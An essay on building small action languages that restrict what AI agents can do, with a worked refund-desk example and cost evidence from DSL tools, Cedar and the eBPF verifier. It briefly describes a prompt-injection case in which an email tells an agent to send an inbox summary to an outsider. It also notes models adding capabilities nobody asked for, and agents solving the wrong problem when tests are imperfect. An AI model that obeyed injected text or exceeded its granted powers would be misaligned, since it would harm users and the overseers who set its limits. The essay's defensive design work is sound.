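# Does AI code generation make bespoke action languages cheap?

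## What is a bespoke action language, and why might AI make one cheap?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software, for example by looking up an order, sending a payment or pointing a telescope. A bespoke action language is a small formal language that a team builds for one such job. The agent has to write its requests in that language, and ordinary software checks each request before anything happens. If the language has no statement for deleting a customer's account, the agent cannot delete one through it, even if it is told to or misreads its instructions.

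An action language is a small formal language whose programs are the actions an agent may request. It is a type of domain-specific language (DSL), a language made for one kind of task, as SQL is for database queries. Building one used to take someone who knew how to design a language, and few teams could justify that for a single task. Language models can now draft much of the code, and some practitioners conclude that cost is becoming a weaker objection. *LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World*, a July 2026 essay on the programmer's blog yage.ai, makes this argument. It is less clear whether the work has gone away or has moved to the people who must check what the model drafted.

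### One request at a refund desk

Imagine an online shop that lets an agent handle complaints. The agent should be able to find an order, refund money, send one of a few prepared messages, pass a case to a member of staff, and repeat these steps for a list of orders. The shop has one rule: a single run may refund at most 200 euros without approval. A language for this desk needs a grammar, meaning the rules that say which texts count as programs of the language. Eight lines are enough:

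```
program   = statement { statement }
statement = find | refund | message | escalate | loop
find      = "find order" ORDER
refund    = "refund" AMOUNT
message   = "message" TEMPLATE
escalate  = "escalate"
loop      = "for each order in" LIST "do" program "end"
TEMPLATE  = "apology" | "refund_sent" | "need_details"
```

Each line defines one part of the language. Words in quotation marks appear in the program exactly as written, a vertical bar means "or", and curly brackets mean "any number of times". ORDER stands for an order number, AMOUNT for a sum in euros, and LIST for a list of orders that the shop's own software has fixed before the program runs.

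Suppose a customer complains that the cup in order 4417 arrived broken. The agent reads the complaint and writes:

```
find order 4417
refund 35.00
message refund_sent
```

The three lines are still only text, and nothing has run. The parser is the code that reads the text according to the grammar and either turns it into a structure or rejects it. Here it produces a list of three statements, each with its order number, amount or template in a labelled field. If the agent had written "delete order 4417", the parser would have rejected the text, because no statement in the grammar begins with "delete". The validator then checks the parsed program against further rules before it runs. It adds up the refunds, gets 35 euros, and accepts the program.

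The interpreter then runs the accepted program step by step. For "refund 35.00" it calls a primitive, a basic operation of the language that interacts with systems outside the program. This primitive sends a payment request to the shop's bank, and 35 euros leave the account.

Now the agent tries to compensate everyone whose parcel came late:

```
for each order in late_parcels do
  refund 45.00
  message apology
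end
```

The list holds five orders. The program is grammatically valid, so the parser accepts it. The validator then multiplies 45 by five, gets 225 euros, which is over the limit, and rejects the program before the first payment goes out. A validator that compared each refund separately with the limit would accept it. The agent gets an error and can shorten the program or escalate the case.

The grammar alone could not have done this, because it describes the form of a program and cannot add up sums of money. Some tools let a grammar restrict what a model can write. llama.cpp, a program for running language models, does this with a notation much like the one above, which its *GBNF Guide* describes. Under such a constraint, the agent could never write "delete order 4417", but it could still write the 225-euro program.

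Published agent designs work along the same lines. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Erik Meijer calls the sequence "generate, verify, then execute". In his example, a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one of the emails contains instructions to send the summary to an outsider. This is a prompt injection, in which the model treats text as a command when it should treat it as data. In Meijer's design, the model writes the whole workflow before the agent fetches any mail. A checker then compares the workflow with a policy, for instance that the content of fetched mail may not flow into a message to an outside address.

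*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data from one query to the next, has a plan language with six kinds of step. Only tool steps may produce effects outside the system, and each must include the agent's reason for taking it. Anyone checking what a plan can do outside the system can therefore start with its tool steps.

The parser, validator, interpreter and primitives make up the trusted code, which must be correct for the restriction to hold. The agent is not part of it, so refunds stay under 200 euros even if the agent is confused or under an attacker's influence, provided that the trusted code works. Even a perfect validator can't prevent a bug in the refund primitive, such as a mix-up between euros and cents, from making it pay out a hundred times too much or too little.

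What each primitive can do matters as much as how many primitives there are. *LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World* gives the example of GitHub, the site where programmers share code. An agent can trigger a workflow there with one narrow, well-defined request, but the workflow can then run shell commands, read and write files or use the network. The refund desk's "message" statement takes one of three templates for the same reason, because an agent that could write free text could promise a customer anything.

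None of this ensures that the agent makes good decisions. If the cup in order 4417 was never broken, the program that refunds it still passes every check. As the yage.ai author notes, getting through the parser and compiler shows only that a program obeys the rules somebody wrote down.

### The alternatives: Python and fixed tools

The shop could instead let the agent write Python, a general-purpose programming language. Python already has loops and conditions, and models have been trained on a lot of it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* proposes that agents write programs that use outside systems, instead of calling those systems one request at a time. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to such systems. In one example, the agent loads only the tool descriptions it needs, which cuts the text it has to process from 150,000 tokens (the word fragments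 that models read) to 2,000.

But agent-written code needs a secure environment with sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, as Anthropic acknowledges. A sandbox isolates a program so that it can do little damage. A Python program can open files and network connections as easily as it can call a refund function, so somebody has to block everything the shop doesn't want the program to do.

allentraid, in *We made the AI write in a language it can't break out of*, describes the choice as one of starting points. Restricting a general language means beginning with a language that can do everything and blocking each escape route; building a DSL means beginning with nothing and adding one capability at a time. The two approaches also fail differently when the builder forgets something. A forgotten block in the Python version leaves a hole. A forgotten capability in the refund-desk language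 leaves the agent unable to do some legitimate task, and people notice that sooner.

Fixed tools are more common; according to Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, most agents that use MCP call their tools directly. The developer describes each function with a schema, which lists the fields of a request and the type of value each field may hold. As OpenAI's *Function calling* explains, the model supplies the data and the developer's code performs the action.

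A schema can enforce detailed rules, but it checks only one call at a time. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, the schema for a bank transfer accepts either a pair of internal accounts or the international codes for a wire transfer, never a mixture. But five separate refunds of 45 euros would each pass, even if their total exceeded the shop's limit. The refund tool could keep a running total and refuse the fifth, but by then four customers would already have their money. With an action language, the validator can check the whole plan before the first step runs.

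That advantage disappears when the agent can't plan ahead. The yage.ai author concedes that direct calls work better than a complete plan when each step depends on the result of the last. He also doubts that there is a sharp border between direct calls and a DSL, which he informally defines as roughly a set of domain operations, rules for combining them, and a format for storing the resulting program. A web service that accepts an entire plan as structured data and checks it before acting already has an action language.

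### Four costs

A bespoke action language has four kinds of cost, and one can fall without the others.

One part of the work is deciding what the language should allow. Someone who knows the shop has to say whether the 200-euro limit applies per run, per customer or per day, and whether the agent may refund postage. Once these answers are precise enough to check code against, they form a specification, which is a statement of what the language should allow and do.

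Precise specifications are harder to write than they look. In Meijer's example, a user wants an agent to delete two text files, foo.txt and bar.txt. The obvious condition is that both files are gone afterwards, but a program that deletes every text file on the disk also satisfies it, so the specification must also require that all other files stay.

Software can take over some of the work around these decisions. *NOMOS* (2026) is a system that turns an organisation's written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls. For example, it can turn an airline's policy into a rule that stops the agent from changing flights on a basic-economy booking. Its compiler ties each policy clause to a condition and to the tools it governs. A person still has to prepare the vocabulary of conditions and two accompanying tables once for each domain.

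Building a bespoke action language also requires writing the code for its grammar, parser, validator, interpreter and primitives, along with error messages that an agent can act on. Enthusiasts have this work in mind when they talk about AI.

Auditing takes work too. An audit is the examination, by people or machines, that someone relies on when declaring the language fit for use. For the refund desk, it would have to establish that every program the validator accepts stays within the limit, and two sample programs aren't enough to establish that. An auditor can read the code line by line. Machines can help by fuzzing (running the code on very many generated inputs to find failures) or by differential testing (running two implementations on the same inputs and examining every disagreement).

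Finally, keeping the language in use takes work. Someone has to add a new statement when the shop starts to offer vouchers, and fix the refund primitive when the bank changes its payment interface. Agents also need instructions and examples, because the refund-desk language wasn't in any model's training data. Even advocates acknowledge this work, as Unmesh Joshi does in *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026).

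Reducing one of these costs can leave the others unchanged or raise them. For example, a model can draft the validator in a minute, but someone still has to decide whether the limit applies per run or per day. If the model picks one without saying so, the auditor also has to find that choice.

### The telescope language

The yage.ai author came to the subject through astrophotography. In an earlier article, *Integrating AI with Robotics Systems to Impact the World*, he describes a system in which a GPT model controls a telescope and its camera. He considered a DSL with operations such as taking a photo, focusing and pointing at a celestial object. Since he would control the interpreter, he could leave out anything dangerous. But the work of defining the language and its interpreter deterred him. The basic operations were easy to list, but useful observing sessions need loops and conditions,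 and adding those meant rebuilding what every programming language already has.

So he chose Python and restricted what its programs could do. He wrapped the telescope's operations in a class, a bundle of functions meant to be the program's only way to reach the equipment. His software parsed each program before running it and stopped if it found an import statement, which would have brought in outside code. For the remaining risks he relied on lists of permitted or forbidden functions, a sandbox, and people reading the generated code. He admitted that the method was not foolproof and that doing it properly might take a professional security audit. Giving up the DSL saved him the work of building a language, but he still had to ask whether his restrictions held.

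The trial runs mostly went well. One request was to check the altitude of the galaxy M101 and, if it was above 30 degrees, take 50 exposures of 300 seconds each. The program had to shift the telescope's aim slightly after every five exposures and reset the telescope if M101 sank below 30 degrees during the run. The model wrote a program that did all of this but left out the command to save the exposures. A human reviewer caught the omission. A telescope DSL would have caught it only if its designer had thought to require that every exposure be saved.

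The idea of giving each domain its own language already existed at about that time. In 2023 zainhoda argued in *LLMs ❤️ DSLs* that agents should write a DSL for the application to execute, partly because an application that never runs arbitrary code is easier to protect from prompt injection. The post sketches languages for video animation, medical diagnosis, marketing campaigns and half a dozen other fields. ChatGPT wrote the sample programs, which are only mock-ups of such languages.

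*Disposable Software and the Compressed Reality*, a post on yage.ai, recounts how a piece of throwaway software changed its writer's mind. He wanted to know what had changed in a batch of relabelled training data. Programming a proper viewer would have taken an hour or two, too long for a ten-minute check, and in the past he would have looked at ten random samples and hoped they were representative. Instead he asked an AI for a website that displayed every change. It was ready in two minutes, and he no longer needed it once he had made his decision. He concluded that when code takes almost no effort to produce, it is worth building a good tool for a tiny need.

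In the July 2026 essay he applies this to DSLs. AI can help people try out abstractions, write parsers, add validators and prepare examples, which reduces the effort that once drove him to Python. He thinks this also lets teams decide later whether a language is worth having. They used to have to predict, before they began, whether they would use it often enough to justify the work. Now they can build one for a few similar tasks, then keep it, salvage the useful primitives or delete it. He writes that storing the code is easy, and that the main burdens are maintenance and the confusion that stale languages cause when they clutter the material a model reads.

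His argument applies only when the domain's actions are fairly stable, the system can check the outcomes that matter, and the language is not so narrow that it shuts out legitimate requests. He argues from experience and gives no figures for the hours or money that a language took before AI or takes now.

The website example may not carry over to an action language. The website showed its user something and then disappeared, and a mistake in it might have led him to send the wrong batch back for relabelling. People rely on an action language as a barrier, so a mistake in it continues to affect every program that runs behind it, possibly without anyone noticing.

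This objection builds on a warning in the essay itself: a single model might misunderstand a task, write a program based on that misunderstanding, and then write tests that agree with it, so that everything passes and the result is wrong. The warning is about programs written in a DSL, but the same can happen when the model writes the DSL. Meijer presents his scheme as one in which nobody needs to trust the AI or anything it produces. This is fair as long as people wrote the validator, but if a model drafted it, they have to trust something the AI produced.

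It may be hard to find someone who can audit a restricted language that an AI designed. At the refund desk, the manager knows the purpose of the 200-euro rule but may never have read code. A programmer can read the validator but may have only the model's explanation of what the rule was supposed to mean.

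## What did such languages cost when people wrote them?

The yage.ai author gave up his telescope language because it looked like too much work, but he never estimated how much. Other people did measure the work on their languages, mostly in the 2010s, and their figures are the closest thing to a baseline for judging what AI can save. Some counted the days it took to build a language. Others described the tests, proofs and repairs it took to trust a language to keep programs within limits. The two sets come from different projects, so they can't simply be added together. The figures are also historical, because people designed these languages and wrote the code.

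### Ten days to build a language

The most encouraging figures come from Juha-Pekka Tolvanen and Steven Kelly's *Effort Used to Create Domain-Specific Modeling Languages with MetaEdit+* (2018), which compares ten languages built with a tool called MetaEdit+. Each took 3 to 15 working days, and the average was 10. That includes the generator, which turns a program in the language into ordinary source code.

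With these modelling languages, an engineer described a product in the terms of its domain, usually by drawing a diagram, and the generator produced the software. Companies used them for applications including heart-rate monitors, touch-screen interfaces and the remote control of heating systems.

The study recorded the development effort in detail for two of the ten cases, both realistically sized languages. The other eight were published cases in which companies had used the same tool. The ten are therefore not independent measurements from industry. In an interview with tomassetti.me, Tolvanen named Panasonic, Porsche and Polar among the companies, and said that many people expect the work to take years and are surprised to hear that it takes days.

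*Model-Driven Development Challenges and Solutions* (Tolvanen and Kelly, 2016) charts six industrial cases in which the customers built the languages themselves and recorded the time they took. The paper also cites a 2012 experiment by El Kouhen and colleagues, who implemented BPMN, a graphical notation for business processes, with five tools. It took half a day with MetaEdit+, 5 days with the next fastest tool and 25 days with the slowest, although the participants knew the technology behind the slower tools best.

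The difference between tools was fiftyfold, but BPMN probably suited the winner, MetaEdit+. The notation has many graphical symbols, and MetaEdit+ was the only one of the five tools with a visual editor for drawing them. Tolvanen and Kelly point this out themselves.

BPMN already existed, so the participants in the experiment didn't have to work out what the language should contain. They only had to implement it, and a good tool reduced that work to an afternoon long before language models could write a parser.

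Some projects took far more work than Tolvanen and Kelly's ten-day average. They mention tooling for insurance products that took 3.5 person-years, about 77 times that average at 220 working days a year. But the insurance project may have been much larger than a language for heart-rate monitors, and its team may have had less experience. Tolvanen and Kelly consider comparisons across domains fruitless, and this one can't show how much of the gap was due to the tool.

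They also have a commercial interest in the answer. According to the slides for *Domain-Specific Modeling for Architecture-Centric Software Engineering* (2023), Tolvanen works for MetaCase, which sells MetaEdit+. He has also advised on more than 100 such languages. Even if every figure is accurate, companies that finished in two weeks had more reason to publish than companies that struggled for a year. Ten days is therefore best read as what a team can achieve with a mature tool and, in some cases, expert help.

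A modelling language also has to meet a lower standard than an action language. It is meant to save engineers work, and if its generator produces faulty code for a heart-rate monitor, they can find the fault when they test the monitor. Nobody relies on a modelling language as a barrier against an agent, so the ten-day figure is little help in estimating how long it takes to make sure that an action language has no missing checks.

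### The work that comes before the code

A new language took ten days and a known one took half a day. The generators may explain part of the difference, and the work of deciding what the new language should contain probably explains another part. *When and How to Develop Domain-Specific Languages* (Mernik, Heering and Sloane, 2005) divides the development of a DSL into five phases and rates how well the language-building tools of the time supported each one except deployment, which the survey leaves out. The middle column applies the phases to the refund desk.

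| Phase | At the refund desk | Tool support in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Is a language worth building at all? | None |
| Analysis | What counts as a refund, and what differs from case to case? | Separate tools, not yet integrated |
| Design | Which statements should exist, and what does each one mean? | Weak |
| Implementation | Parser, validator, interpreter | Strong |
| Deployment | Bringing the language into use | Not rated |

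In practice the phases overlap. A programmer writing the validator may discover that nobody has said whether postage counts towards the limit, and then the analysis has to start again.

Mernik and colleagues say that developing a domain-specific language (DSL) is hard because it takes both knowledge of the domain and skill in language development, and few people have both. Teams often put off the decision to develop one indefinitely. Mernik and colleagues add that most DSLs never get beyond a library, a collection of functions that programmers call from an ordinary language.

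Domain analysis means finding out what the people in a field know and take for granted. The analyst works from technical documents, existing code, customer surveys and conversations with experts. Most teams do this informally, but there are methods for it. In one, Feature-Oriented Domain Analysis, the analyst lists the features of the domain and sorts them into those that every case shares and those that vary. Mernik and colleagues demonstrate it on a small language for fetching web pages over unreliable connections.

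The sorting then shapes the language. Some programs fetch two pages in turn and others fetch them at the same time, so the language needs a way to specify which. The interpreter has to keep track of whether a download has succeeded, because that only becomes known while the program runs.

For the refund desk, the order number and the amount vary, so the grammar has a place for each. The currency is always euros, so the grammar leaves it out. If the shop starts selling in Switzerland, somebody has to change the grammar, the validator and the refund primitive to handle a second currency. An analyst who had asked about expansion plans might have avoided this, but a parser generator doesn't help find such requirements.

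The method helps organise what the analyst learns, but Mernik and colleagues found no clear guidelines for turning that knowledge into a language. They also note that the right concepts may emerge only after a team has written a lot of ordinary code for the domain. *High-Level Structure of DSLs* (2017), a practitioner's account, says that identifying the experts and designing suitable abstractions takes a great deal of experience. It adds that designers can copy numbers, arithmetic and comparisons, which nearly every language needs, instead of reinventing them.

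The effort of implementing a language depends on the method. Mernik and colleagues rank a compiler as the most work and an interpreter as somewhat less. Embedding takes the least work, because the designer defines the new operations inside an existing language and can use its parser, editor and debugger. But an embedded language also has all the power of its host, which the refund desk wants to keep from the agent. Restricting that power brings back the problem yage.ai had with Python. An action language therefore usually needs one of the methods that take more work, though its designers can avoid writing a parser by storing programs in a standard data format such as XML.

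Good tools for implementing languages have existed for decades, but not every domain has its own language. Language workbenches, which are tools for defining languages and generating editors and other tools for them, are still rare in practice, according to Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension vs. Adoption*. They tested one called Neverlang in three experiments with students who had never used it. After a training session, nearly 80 percent understood its notation well enough, and 92 percent thought the tool useful, but only 48 percent found it easy to use.

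Students in a classroom can't show how professionals would fare, but the result suggests that learning the workbench takes effort, which the ten-day figure leaves out if the team already knows its tool. A model that drafts the parser in an ordinary programming language could spare the team that effort, which may be greater than the effort of typing the code. The team would still have to answer the questions in the first three rows of the table.

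### What it took to trust Cedar

Cedar is a language for authorization policies, the rules for who may do what in an application. For example, a policy might forbid interns from creating task lists. When a user tries to create one, the application sends a request to Cedar's authorizer, which allows it only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. Cedar's policies determine whether requests are allowed but don't carry them out, so Cedar isn't an action language. But an error in its code could let through a request that a policy was meant to stop, so the code has to meet the same demand as the refund desk's validator.

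*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team largely from Amazon Web Services wrote the central parts of Cedar twice. One version is a short, readable model in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs for a computer to check. This model serves as the specification. The other version is the production code, which is written in Rust, a mainstream language, and contains the optimisations and error messages that users need.

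The team then proved that, in the model, a policy that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it, and that the authorizer denies any request that no policy permits. Cedar also has a validator, which checks a policy before anyone uses it. The team proved that a policy that passes will never cause a type error when it runs, such as by testing whether one user is "less than" another.

These proofs apply to the Lean model, but customers run the Rust code. The team uses differential testing to check that the two agree on millions of generated policies and requests. The parser has no Lean model, partly because the team wasn't sure what it could usefully prove about a parser. Instead, the team tests the parser directly, for example by printing a policy as text, parsing that text, and checking that the same policy comes back. Most of these tests run daily for six hours per target.

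Even random testing took a lot of design work. A random policy usually refers to users and attributes that don't exist, so it tests little besides error handling. The team therefore wrote a generator that first creates a consistent set of data types, then data of those types, and then policies that refer to the data. In a typical run, 35.5 percent of the conditions it generated were still just "true" or "false". Another generator, designed to produce more varied expressions, reduced that share to 9.7 percent.

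Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator, and testing found 21 more in various components. One of the four made the validator run forever on certain inputs, which were so unlikely that random testing never produced one. Testing, however, exposed a gap in the design that proofs about the model alone would not have revealed. An early version of Cedar could report the length of a string, but the model and the production code disagreed about the answer because, for instance, one counted bytes and the other counted characters. The team decided the feature was more confusing than helpful and dropped it. In at least one other case, the error was in the Lean model rather than the production code.

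Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed. In two of them, the parser mishandled malformed policies, crashing on some and accepting others that it should have rejected. The test generators missed these two bugs because they mainly built policies with correct syntax. This gap would matter a great deal for an action language, since an agent can write anything and the parser is the first code to process it.

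The paper's line counts give a rough idea of the proportions. The production code has 15,693 lines. The tests have 20,458, the Lean model 1,673 and the proofs 5,714, for a total of 27,845 lines of assurance, or about 1.8 per line of production code. The paper lists a further 31,391 lines of Rust only as "other". The validator was much harder to prove correct than the rest. Its 532-line model needed 4,686 lines of proof, while the 897-line model of the evaluator and authorizer needed only 347.

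Disselkoen and colleagues don't report working hours, and lines of code are a poor measure of effort. A difficult line of proof may take a day, while a programmer can copy twenty lines of test code in a minute. Cedar is also far larger than the refund desk's eight-line grammar, and it serves many applications, so Amazon can spread the development cost over all of them. A team that adopts Cedar gets the benefit of this work, but one that invents its own language has to decide how much of it to repeat.

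Cedar's team could also have proved the production code itself correct, as others did for seL4, a small operating-system kernel that Disselkoen and colleagues cite as an example. The team decided against it because the proof tools for Rust were too limited and production code generated from Lean would have been hard to debug. Cedar's assurance therefore depends partly on tests.

### The record of the eBPF verifier

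Cedar's developers fixed many of its bugs before release. eBPF, a language in Linux, has a longer public record of faults. It lets people load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to monitor it or to process network traffic. Since a bad program there could take over the machine, a verifier examines each program before it runs and rejects any that might, for instance, access memory it has no right to. A compiler then translates the accepted program into machine code, which calls helper functions in the kernel as it runs. The verifier is like the refund desk's validator, and the helper functions are like its primitives.

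*Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023) counts 56 eBPF vulnerabilities from 2010 to 2023 in CVE, a public catalogue. Most concerned the verifier. Some of the verifier's weaknesses were programming errors. Others were in its specification, so the code could do what its developers intended and still accept an unsafe program.

*Code-Survey* (2024), which used a language model to analyze eBPF's development history, also points to the verifier. The verifier's main file had the most bugs, 425, about three times as many as the next file. Verifier bugs also correlated closely with changes related to eBPF's instructions. This fits the idea that each extension of a language creates new opportunities for bugs in its validator, though busy periods of development could produce the same pattern. The exact counts depend on how well the model classified the changes.

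*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the faults in its collection arose at run time, when accepted programs interacted with the rest of the kernel, and that the verifier accounts for a smaller share. This doesn't have to conflict with the earlier count, which covers only CVE entries. Chen and colleagues also include corrections to the kernel's code and reports from automated testing, and developers fix many security problems in the kernel without giving them a CVE number.

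The newer finding gives someone building an action language a reason to audit more than the validator. Chen and colleagues also describe faults that belong to no single component, because one stage relies on something that the next doesn't preserve. At the refund desk, the validator might count five late parcels and approve 40 euros for each, exactly the 200-euro limit. If the interpreter then reads the list again and finds a sixth parcel, it pays out 240 euros, even though each component could pass its own tests.

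Chen and colleagues also examined Syzkaller, a widely used fuzzing tool for the Linux kernel, on one kernel version. Syzkaller reached code in all the main parts of eBPF, but the faults it found belonged to a small subset of the run-time failures. A test can run a line of code without creating the conditions in which it fails, as Cedar's team also noticed.

A validator can also be too strict. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce 936 reported problems on a current kernel. The verifier rejected the program in 235 cases. The programmer had made a mistake in 191 of them, but in the other 44 the source code was correct, and 12 of those had to be fixed in the verifier itself. The cases come from places such as help forums and bug reports, so they don't measure how often the verifier wrongly rejects programs in everyday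 use. They do show that a validator's maintainers have to deal with legitimate programs it rejects as well as unsafe ones it accepts.

The verifier has grown as people found gaps in its rules and closed them. It is now so large and complex that, according to the 2023 paper, proving it completely correct would be a formidable task. The Linux community has also largely given up on letting users without special privileges load eBPF programs, according to the same paper. In other words, the community no longer trusts the verifier enough to rely on it alone.

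The refund desk's language would be much easier to validate, because its programs can't handle memory addresses and their loops run only over fixed lists. eBPF shows what can happen to a powerful language after years of attacks and extensions. A five-statement language might avoid that if people don't keep adding statements.

### How much of the cost was code?

AI code generation reduces only the time spent writing code. Suppose a language took ten days to create, and eight of them went into the parser, interpreter and other software. If AI reduced that coding time to zero, the language would take two days, a fifth of the original time. If only three of the ten days had gone into code, seven would remain, and the saving would be less than a third.

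The published figures don't show which case is closer to the truth. Tolvanen and Kelly found that few reports divide the effort between the language, its generators and its tools. Companies may not want to share such figures, or may never have collected them. Academic languages are often incomplete because nobody meant to use them in practice. Mernik and colleagues ended their survey by asking whether anyone could reliably quantify the costs and benefits of DSLs. Twenty years later, *Where does the money go?* (2025) was still proposing to measure how hours are distributed across modelling activities, by asking experts for estimates.

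In the BPMN experiment, implementing a language that had already been designed took half a day with the best tool. Users of the same tool typically needed 5 to 15 days to create a new language of their own. If the two were comparable, writing code would have been a small part of the total for these teams. But they also had to write generators, and their languages differed in size, so the comparison can't give a percentage. A team without such a tool would have taken much longer to write the code, and AI would save it correspondingly more time.

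Where security depends on the language, production code is a smaller share of the code. Disselkoen and colleagues count the lines in Cedar's production code, tests, model and proofs, and production code makes up 36 percent of the total. AI models can write tests and proofs too, so the other 64 percent might also become cheaper. Someone would still have to judge whether those tests and proofs cover what matters, and none of these sources gives the number of hours that took.

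## What can models draft now, and at what price?

Nobody recorded how much of the work on the older languages was coding, but coding is the part a language model can most easily take over. Since 2024 several people have had models build languages or compilers, from a small format for sponsorship money to a C compiler. They reported a good deal about what the models produced, less about what it cost, and almost nothing about the hours people spent.

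### The drafting loop

A team doesn't need a model that gets everything right in one answer. It can work in a loop:

1. Someone describes the domain in plain language.
2. The model drafts a grammar.
3. The model writes a parser for the grammar, and tests for the parser.
4. A program runs the tests.
5. The model reads the error messages and repairs the code, and the tests run again.

At the refund desk, the description might be a page from the manager that lists what the agent may do. The model turns that page into something like the eight-line grammar and writes a parser. Each test pairs an input with the result the parser should produce. For example, "refund 35.00" should become a refund statement with an amount of 35 euros, and "delete order 4417" should cause an error.

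Suppose the first parser can't handle a loop inside another loop because it treats the first "end" as closing both loops. A test with nested loops fails, the error message gives the line, and the model corrects the code. Nobody at the shop has to know how a parser works for this. But if neither the description nor the tests mention negative amounts, the parser may accept "refund -35.00", and every test will still pass.

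Parsers suit this loop because models have seen many of them in training, and because each input has a clear expected output, so a program can immediately check whether the parser is right. Interpreters and compilers largely share these advantages. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), a study of Axon, a compiler for a fairly small language, warns that its findings may not carry over to other kinds of software. One reason is that people have studied compilers more intensively, which may help a coding agent reason about them.

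An action language's primitives have neither advantage. No public code shows how this shop's bank handles a refund request that arrives twice, and a realistic test may have to move money.

### A language for sponsorship money

Jordi Cabot's *Exploring the use of large language models in domain-specific language development* (2025) describes an attempt to build a whole DSL with as little help from a language engineer as possible. The language specifies how an open-source project handles money from sponsors. A program in it names the currency, the minimum and maximum amounts, the people who receive money and the platforms it comes from. Cabot used Claude Sonnet 4 inside Cursor, a code editor in which a model can change files and run programs.

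He first asked the model for a metamodel, which defines the language's concepts and how they relate to each other. He then asked for a textual notation with a parser, a graphical notation with an editor, and a function that exports a program to the file format GitHub expects. He told the model to get each step right before starting the next.

The metamodel came close to the one he had in mind. The main difference was that Claude had added attributes he hadn't asked for and didn't need, which he describes as a well-known tendency of such models. An extra attribute only clutters a funding file, but in an action language it could give the agent a new power. For example, a model trained on many payment systems might add an optional bank account to the "refund" statement, and the agent could then send a customer's refund to somebody else.

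For the textual notation, Cabot had the model write grammars for two tools, ANTLR and TextX. The model produced the ANTLR grammar quickly, which Cabot attributes to the many existing examples. The TextX grammar took several attempts, and Cabot first had to point Claude to the official website because it responded that it didn't know the tool. Cursor then ran both versions on a couple of simple examples, and the model revised the TextX version until the results were identical. This very small-scale differential testing can't reveal a mistake that both versions share, which is a real possibility when the same model wrote both.

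The graphical editor worked, which Cabot considers a major accomplishment because he hadn't told the model what framework to use. But it wasn't good enough for end users, and its icons had little to do with the concepts they stood for. He asked for better icons, based on published advice about visual notations, but the new ones were hardly better. No program can test whether an icon looks like a sponsor, so the model got no error message it could use to correct them.

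Cabot thinks the results are good enough in many situations and improve noticeably when a person handles the concepts and leaves the technical details to the model. For complex and critical domains, he says, teams may want to avoid using a model. He cautions that his evidence is anecdotal and that people should repeat such experiments often. He was already willing to use Claude 4 in situations where he had hesitated to use Claude 3.7.

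### How often does a drafted grammar work?

One experiment did count successes and failures, though with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. In *From a Natural to a Formal Language with DSL Assistant*, Mosthaf and Wąsowski (2024) had it write 12 grammars for each of 18 domains, including knitting patterns, legal contracts and smart homes, for a total of 216. Their tool passed each grammar to Xtext, which generates a parser and other software from a grammar and reports errors if it can't.

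About half of the grammars were valid at the first attempt. Results varied widely by domain, and all 12 grammars for agricultural management failed. The tool returned the faulty grammars to GPT-4o with the error messages and allowed up to five repair attempts. GPT-4o repaired 80 percent of them with the earlier conversation in context and 73 percent without it. Each method repaired some grammars that the other did not, and together they repaired 86 percent.

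The kind of error helps explain why repair worked so well. GPT-4o produced 421 different faulty versions, and Xtext rejected 405 of them while compiling the grammar. In those cases the model received an error message identifying a specific problem, such as a missing symbol or a reference to a rule that didn't exist.

A grammar can be valid without being useful. GPT-4o captured the main concepts of every domain and was good at structure, such as a title followed by a list of materials. Its rules for behaviour, such as how to fold paper or stack bricks, were often too simple to be useful. That is a bad sign for action languages, which mostly describe behaviour. Xtext's error messages can't help, because Xtext doesn't check whether a grammar covers what people do in the domain.

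Current models would probably produce far fewer invalid grammars. It is harder to say whether they have also become better at behaviour, since that depends partly on what the person describing the domain thought to mention. Mosthaf and Wąsowski tested only grammars and example programs, and left rules about meaning, such as the refund limit, for later work. They also watched four students use the tool, who found it helpful, but no comparison group worked without it, so the experiment can't show how much time it saved.

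### From a one-day demo to a C compiler

The larger cases are newer and come from reports on single projects. *Vibe-coding a debugger for a DSL* (Breitner 2026) describes the quickest, a demonstration by Joachim Breitner's colleague Emilio Jesús Gallego Arias. Gallego Arias designed a small language inside Lean, the programming language that Cedar's team used for its proofs. He built an evaluator for it and connected the evaluator to the debugger of a widely used code editor, so that a user can stop a program at any line and inspect its variables. The work took one day with GPT-Codex 5.3, though Breitner would have expected it to take weeks.

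Debuggers used to take too much work for most small languages to have one, and one might help somebody auditing an action language. But Gallego Arias didn't have to start from nothing, because Lean already lets programmers add their own notation and run programs in it from inside the editor. Breitner says that doing this had always been possible but required an expert in Lean's large and imperfectly documented programming interface, and that a model can now supply that knowledge.

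Steve Klabnik's Rue is a general-purpose language and a much bigger undertaking. *Thirteen years of Rust and the birth of Rue* (Klabnik, 2025) describes his attempt to find out whether one person with little spare time and no financial backing could build a language. He notes that Mozilla spent seven or eight figures on Rust's developers. He made a mess of his first attempt and dropped it for months. In December 2025 he started again and was much happier with the result. He still called the language "very janky", expected bugs in the machine code it generated, and said it lacked basic features.

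The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Rue had grown to 100,000 lines three weeks after the project appeared on GitHub. Klabnik made the architectural decisions and reviewed changes, while Claude wrote most of the code. If all those lines were written in those three weeks, he had to review nearly 5,000 a day.

The best-documented case is a compiler for C, a language from the 1970s in which much of the world's basic software is written. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on one in parallel, each in a loop that started a new task whenever the last one ended. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under 20,000 dollars. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types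 of processor, and it passes 99 percent of the tests in most of the suites he tried.

The agents worked without active supervision, but Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the environment. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. He looked for existing test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known programs, watched for typical mistakes and designed new tests to catch them.

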